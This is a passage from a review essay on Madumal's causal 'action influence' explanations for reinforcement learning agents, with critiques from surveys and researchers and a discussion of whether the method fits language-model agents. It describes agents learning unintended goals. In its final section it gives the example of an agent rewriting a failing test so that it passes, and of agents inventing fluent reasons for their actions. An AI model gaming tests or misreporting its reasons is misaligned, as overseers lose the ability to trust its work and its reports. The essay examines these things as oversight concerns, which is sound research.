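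Madumal and colleagues had people rate the explanations on Hoffman's satisfaction scale, which has an item on whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. Answers to that item might have given a hint about calibration, but the researchers reported results only for four other items. The missing answers would also have recorded only people's opinion of their own judgement, which the Ms. Pacman results suggest is a poor guide.

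In the coffee experiment, Singh and colleagues deliberately built agents that performed badly, yet participants who saw the extra images reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034). If this was trust in the agents, the explanations increased trust that the agents did not deserve, which would be dangerous.

But the questions were about "the tool", which the paper does not define. Its hypothesis refers to trust in the agent and its results to trust in the system, while the accompanying satisfaction questions were about the error reports participants had read. Some participants may well have thought "the tool" meant those reports. The reports with images did help participants find the cause of a failure, so higher trust in those reports would have been warranted. The result is therefore not evidence for or against calibrated trust.

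In *CausalXRL*, Zhang and colleagues used three of Madumal's labels (confident, predictable and reliable), but their statements were clearly about the explanations, for example that these were consistent with the agents' strategies. The experts' average ratings were between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5, and there was no comparison group. These ratings show that a few experts liked the causal graphs, but not how far they would rely on the agent.

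### Explanation as a dialogue

Madumal and colleagues suggested that trust might need more interaction than their StarCraft II experiment had allowed. Participants could ask several questions about a clip but could not dispute the answers. The group already had a protocol for dialogue that allows such disputes, which it first described in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018).

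The researchers built the protocol from patterns they found in 398 existing dialogues. Of these, 145 came from US Supreme Court transcripts, 118 from interviews by journalists, 85 from conversations with chatbots and 50 from question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The researchers labelled each passage by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counter-argument.

A dialogue can start with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer responds to a question by explaining or asking for clarification. The listener can then acknowledge the explanation, dispute it or ask a follow-up question. A dispute opens an argument within the dialogue, and the other side can agree, make a counter-argument or explain further. The dialogue then returns to the explanation or ends.

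An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton had a stage for examining whether the listener had understood. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their data and treat the listener's acknowledgement as the examination. People may normally talk this way, but relying on acknowledgement is a weakness for oversight, because people can accept an explanation they have misunderstood.

The group tested the protocol with 14 people playing the computer version of Ticket to Ride, a game in which players compete to build railway routes between cities. A software agent tracked the opponent's gaze and moves and predicted which routes the opponent would build. It explained these predictions to the player through a chat window, so its explanations were about another person's actions rather than its own.

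In one exchange, the agent predicted that the opponent would extend a route to Kansas City. The player asked about Pittsburgh, and the agent predicted a route from there to Houston, explaining that the opponent had repeatedly looked at that path. The player disagreed, saying the opponent was heading for El Paso. The agent accepted this and added that the opponent was now looking at El Paso, and the dialogue ended. The exchange fits the protocol whether or not the player was right.

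Of the 101 dialogues in the experiment, 96 followed the protocol. The other five broke it because players made moves in parallel, such as starting an argument before a follow-up question was answered. The high figure is partly due to the design, since a hidden human wrote the agent's messages according to the protocol and ended any dialogue in which the player made a move the protocol did not allow. The experiment therefore shows that players rarely broke the rules when the other side kept to them. It did not compare the protocol with another or measure understanding or trust.

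The group also did not connect the protocol to its causal model. Its experiments do not show whether people who can challenge a causal explanation would predict an agent better or notice sooner when the explanation is wrong.

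## How surveys and critics have judged the work

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning have mostly credited Madumal's work with considering the person who receives the explanation, and faulted it for needing someone to draw the causal graph. Critics concerned with high-stakes decisions ask whether people should rely on this kind of explanation at all.

### Credit for attention to the listener

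*Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey by Puiutta and Veith, came out in May 2020, a few months after the AAAI paper. They sorted methods by whether they explain a whole policy or a single decision, and by whether the agent is readable by design or needs explaining afterwards. They described one method from each of the four combinations in detail, using Madumal's as the example of after-the-fact explanations of single decisions. They generally chose the newest paper in each group, so its selection was not in itself a mark of quality.

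Of the 13 methods Puiutta and Veith selected, only five came with an evaluation of whether non-experts found them satisfying or useful. Their discussion singles out Madumal's as one of the three among those five that also offered contrastive explanations. They also proposed a definition of interpretability under which the final aim is for people to be able to predict what a model will do. Madumal's StarCraft II experiments tested whether people could do this, with some success. However, the definition does not require explanations to give the agent's actual reasons.

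Few later methods have been tested as much as Madumal's. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2025 and published in final form in October 2026, counts 238 papers that fall directly within the field. Only 55 of them include a user study, and the same number compare their explanations with those of another method. Madumal's group did both. According to the survey, Stephanie Milani and colleagues had already criticized the field for too few user studies and too few comparisons in their 2024 survey.

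Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, praise causal models for resembling the way people think. Madumal started from that premise, so their praise adds little to the evidence. They also class his explanations as "proactive", meaning that they look ahead to consequences. If someone asks why a car stopped, a reactive answer is that a pedestrian appeared, and a proactive one is that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. The label fits because Madumal's causal chains run forward from an action to a reward.

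Puiutta and Veith correctly report that the explanations did significantly better on task prediction and satisfaction, "but not for trust", although the abstract of Madumal's paper lists trust among the improvements. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) and the survey by Krajna and colleagues all describe the method without mentioning that Madumal's group measured trust and found no significant change.

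### The hand-drawn graph and other faults

Krajna and colleagues criticize the original method because the designer has to supply the causal graph in advance and the structural equations predict the agent's actions poorly. The second criticism, which comes from a follow-up paper by Madumal's group, is too sweeping. The equations predicted poorly for the two-legged robot, but in StarCraft II they nearly always predicted the right action. Krajna and colleagues note that the follow-up replaced the equations with a decision tree but kept the hand-drawn graph, so large domains remained a problem.

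*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also identifies the hand-crafted graph as the work's shortcoming. As possible remedies, it lists the method of Yu and colleagues and two methods that learn a sparse causal graph, by Volodin (2021) and by Herlau and Larsen (2022), and suggests that either of those two could be used to build action influence models. In Herlau and Larsen's method the agent uses the graph while it trains, so an explanation drawn from that graph would more plausibly describe the agent than one drawn from a graph the agent never used.

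Dazeley and colleagues miss this weakness. They write that Madumal used "a learnt model", in contrast to methods that receive their model beforehand, but only the equations were learnt and the graph was drawn by hand. This matters for oversight because a hand-drawn graph contains only the connections its designer already had in mind. A learned graph can show its designer something unexpected, as when Yu and colleagues found that one lacked an arrow it should have had.

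The 2025 survey makes a mistake in the other direction. It states that only one work, a 2011 system that advised students on which courses to take, explains an action by the future actions it makes possible. Madumal's distal explanations also do this, for a reinforcement learning agent, and they produced the largest benefit in any of the group's experiments. The survey describes the distal model only as a way of producing causal chains with a decision tree, so it leaves out what was probably the most useful part.

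### Explaining why the agent has its goal

Dazeley and colleagues have a more basic objection, which applies to nearly the whole field. They start from Böhm and Pfister's psychological model, in which people explain behaviour by referring to what someone did and perceived, the person's goals, passing moods and lasting character, and events outside anyone's control. They adapt this model to reinforcement learning and rank explanations by how much they reveal about the agent's intentions. "Zero-order" explanations cover only what the agent perceived and how it acted. "First-order" explanations add its current goal and its disposition, by which they mean a temporary internal state that leads it to favour one goal over another. Higher-order explanations also cover other actors and social expectations.

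Some critics place most existing work, Madumal's included, at order zero and consider it useful mainly to developers looking for bugs. They want agents that can balance several objectives and explain how they did so. A robot that has to tidy a room without breaking anything could then explain that it rejected the fastest action because another was safer.

The ranking seems fair even though Madumal's explanations end with a goal, because the goal is the same every time and nothing in the explanation accounts for why the agent is pursuing it. Dazeley and colleagues accept this for an agent with a single preset goal, since the user either knows the goal already or can be told it by the developers. That concedes too much, because an agent can learn a different goal from the one it was set, as the CoinRun agent did. An overseer therefore needs to know which goal the agent is pursuing, even when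 it was given only one.

Dazeley and colleagues cite a study by Anderson of 124 people, who understood an agent better when they saw explanations of both its perceptions and its behaviour, but found the combination disproportionately tiring to take in. As a solution, Dazeley and colleagues propose a conversation that begins with the most general explanation and adds detail until the person is satisfied. This resembles Madumal's dialogue protocol and has the same weakness, because a person may be satisfied and still have misunderstood.

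### The environment or the network

None of these criticisms is directly about whether the reasons in Madumal's explanations are the agent's own. Krajna and colleagues come closest by proposing that a truthful explanation must take into account the decision-maker's attitude to risk and the limits of its computation, neither of which Madumal's models represent.

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (November 2026), Rountree, Verma and colleagues group Madumal's action influence models with methods that work "at the environment or policy level" and do not impose causal structure on the concepts a network has learned. They regard their own method, which does impose that structure, as complementary. Their description of Madumal's work is fair, since his equations describe the environment.

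Rountree and colleagues keep most of a trained network fixed and add a layer of human-readable concepts, followed by a new output stage. Everything the network does must pass through these concepts. One test used an aircraft that follows another in formation, with four concepts: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Two of the four apply at any moment. To find out how much each concept matters, the researchers replace its internal representation with one from a different situation and measure how much the output changes. Concepts that do not apply should have almost no effect.

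An earlier concept-based method recognised the pursuit concepts with 91.2% accuracy and the climb and dive concepts with 98.2%. Yet the concepts that applied accounted for only 50.0% of the effect on the aircraft's controls, the share expected if the effect were spread at random over all four concepts. With the new method, they accounted for 94.5%. In a separate test, mislabelling a tenth of the training data reduced the new method's share from 97.3% to 71.6% but hardly changed its accuracy at recognising concepts.

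These experiments did not include Madumal's models, but they bear on his group's reliance on predictive accuracy as a test, because two systems with similar accuracy differed greatly in whether their concepts drove the output. The new method still needs people to choose and label the concepts, much as Madumal's needs people to choose the variables, and its causal claims hold for the modified network, not the original one. It also requires access to the network's internals, whereas Madumal's models can be fitted from a record of states and actions, which may be all that an outside overseer can get.

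### Arguments against this kind of explanation

Gyevnar and Towers, who discuss Madumal's experiment, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, such as find a fault in an agent or work alongside it, because ratings of confidence or understanding record only opinions. Madumal's group partly did this. It tested understanding by asking participants to predict what an agent would do, and its collaborative task came close to a test of teamwork. But it relied on ratings to measure trust and satisfaction, and it never asked participants to find a fault.

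Tim Miller and Cynthia Rudin have made general arguments that apply to this work but are not aimed at it. Miller's is striking because he supervised and co-authored the work with Madumal. In his 2023 paper *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, he argued that decision-support tools should stop recommending an answer and then explaining it. People often ignore such recommendations or follow them blindly, and many do not engage with the explanations enough to make better decisions. He proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person considers the options and the machine supplies evidence for and against each one.

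The StarCraft II agent plays the game itself rather than recommending actions, but an overseer watching it must still decide whether to step in. Madumal's templates give the overseer only reasons for what the agent did. His model could supply more, because it already works out a causal chain for the alternative action when answering a "why not?" question. The explanation then uses that chain to justify the agent's choice as "more desirable". A version based on Miller's ideas would show both chains and what each action is likely to gain, and leave the judgement to the overseer. The calculations would barely change, although the hand-drawn graph would still limit which gains could appear.

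Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to any attempt to explain opaque models after the fact. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* was about models used in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. She argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original, while any other explanation is wrong some of the time, so people cannot safely rely on it. She also rejected the common belief that readable models must be less accurate.

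Both halves of this argument apply to Madumal's surrogate trees. On LunarLander, the tree often disagreed with the agent, so many of its explanations could not be right. On StarCraft II, a tree with only four leaves almost always agreed with the agent, so one could ask why the tree shouldn't play instead. One possible answer is that a few bad moves can lose a game, so a tree that usually agrees with a good player may still play badly.

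Evidence from other work suggests that the amount of performance lost by making an agent readable varies. Puiutta and Veith describe a method by Verma and colleagues that replaces a neural network for driving a simulated racing car with a short, readable program. The network set faster lap times, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noisy or blocked sensors, and did better on tracks not used in training, so an overseer might well prefer it. Puiutta and Veith nevertheless found that most researchers build a complex agent and explain it afterwards, apparently because that is easier than building a simple one that works.

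The best reply to Rudin on Madumal's behalf is that people can usefully predict an agent without any access to its internals, as drivers anticipate one another without knowing what the others are thinking. In the collaborative task, distal explanations clearly helped people choose their own next step, and this benefit did not depend on the tree being a true copy of the network. Anyone can also check a prediction by waiting to see what the agent does. This seems a good defence of using the explanations to work with an agent that behaves normally. It is weaker for high-stakes oversight, where the cases that matter are often those in which past behaviour is a poor guide and waiting could do too much harm.

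### Agents built on language models

Many newer agents are language models that act by writing text, such as commands to a computer. It is unclear from the surveys whether anyone has built an action influence model for such an agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* has the longest list of related causal methods, but it includes no papers after 2024, and all five methods are for reinforcement learning. *CausalPlan*, from 2025, combines a causal graph with a language model, but it uses the graph to guide the agent's choice of action, not to answer an observer's questions.

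The approach would be difficult to apply to language-model agents because three of its assumptions don't hold for them. The first is that a few named variables can describe the situation. These agents respond to instructions, files, web pages and their own earlier messages, and a single sentence in one of them can change what an agent does. A designer is unlikely to have included a variable for that sentence.

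The method also assumes a fixed list of actions and fits its equations to many examples of each, but a language-model agent may never write the same command twice. Grouping commands under labels such as "edit a file" would make the list short again, but it would hide what the edit changed, which is what an overseer most wants to know. Zhang and colleagues made a similar complaint about arrows labelled "attack".

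The most serious loss is probably the known reward. Madumal's designer could take the goal from the game's reward, whereas a language-model agent gets its task from a user's request, which may be vague, and brings habits from training on other tasks. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test might rewrite the test so that it passes. An explanation based on a graph with "tests passed" as its reward variable would justify the edit as a step towards the goal, in the same way that it would justify repairing the program.

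The approach might still work for an agent with a narrow job. A customer-service agent may have a dozen permitted operations, such as issuing a refund or passing a case to a person, and a database with well-defined fields. A designer could draw a causal graph for such an agent and test whether it predicts the next operation. The graph could also help check the agent's explanations of its own actions, since a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost anything it does. If the agent attributed a refund to a late delivery, but past records showed that delivery dates made no difference to its refunds, the overseer would have reason to investigate.
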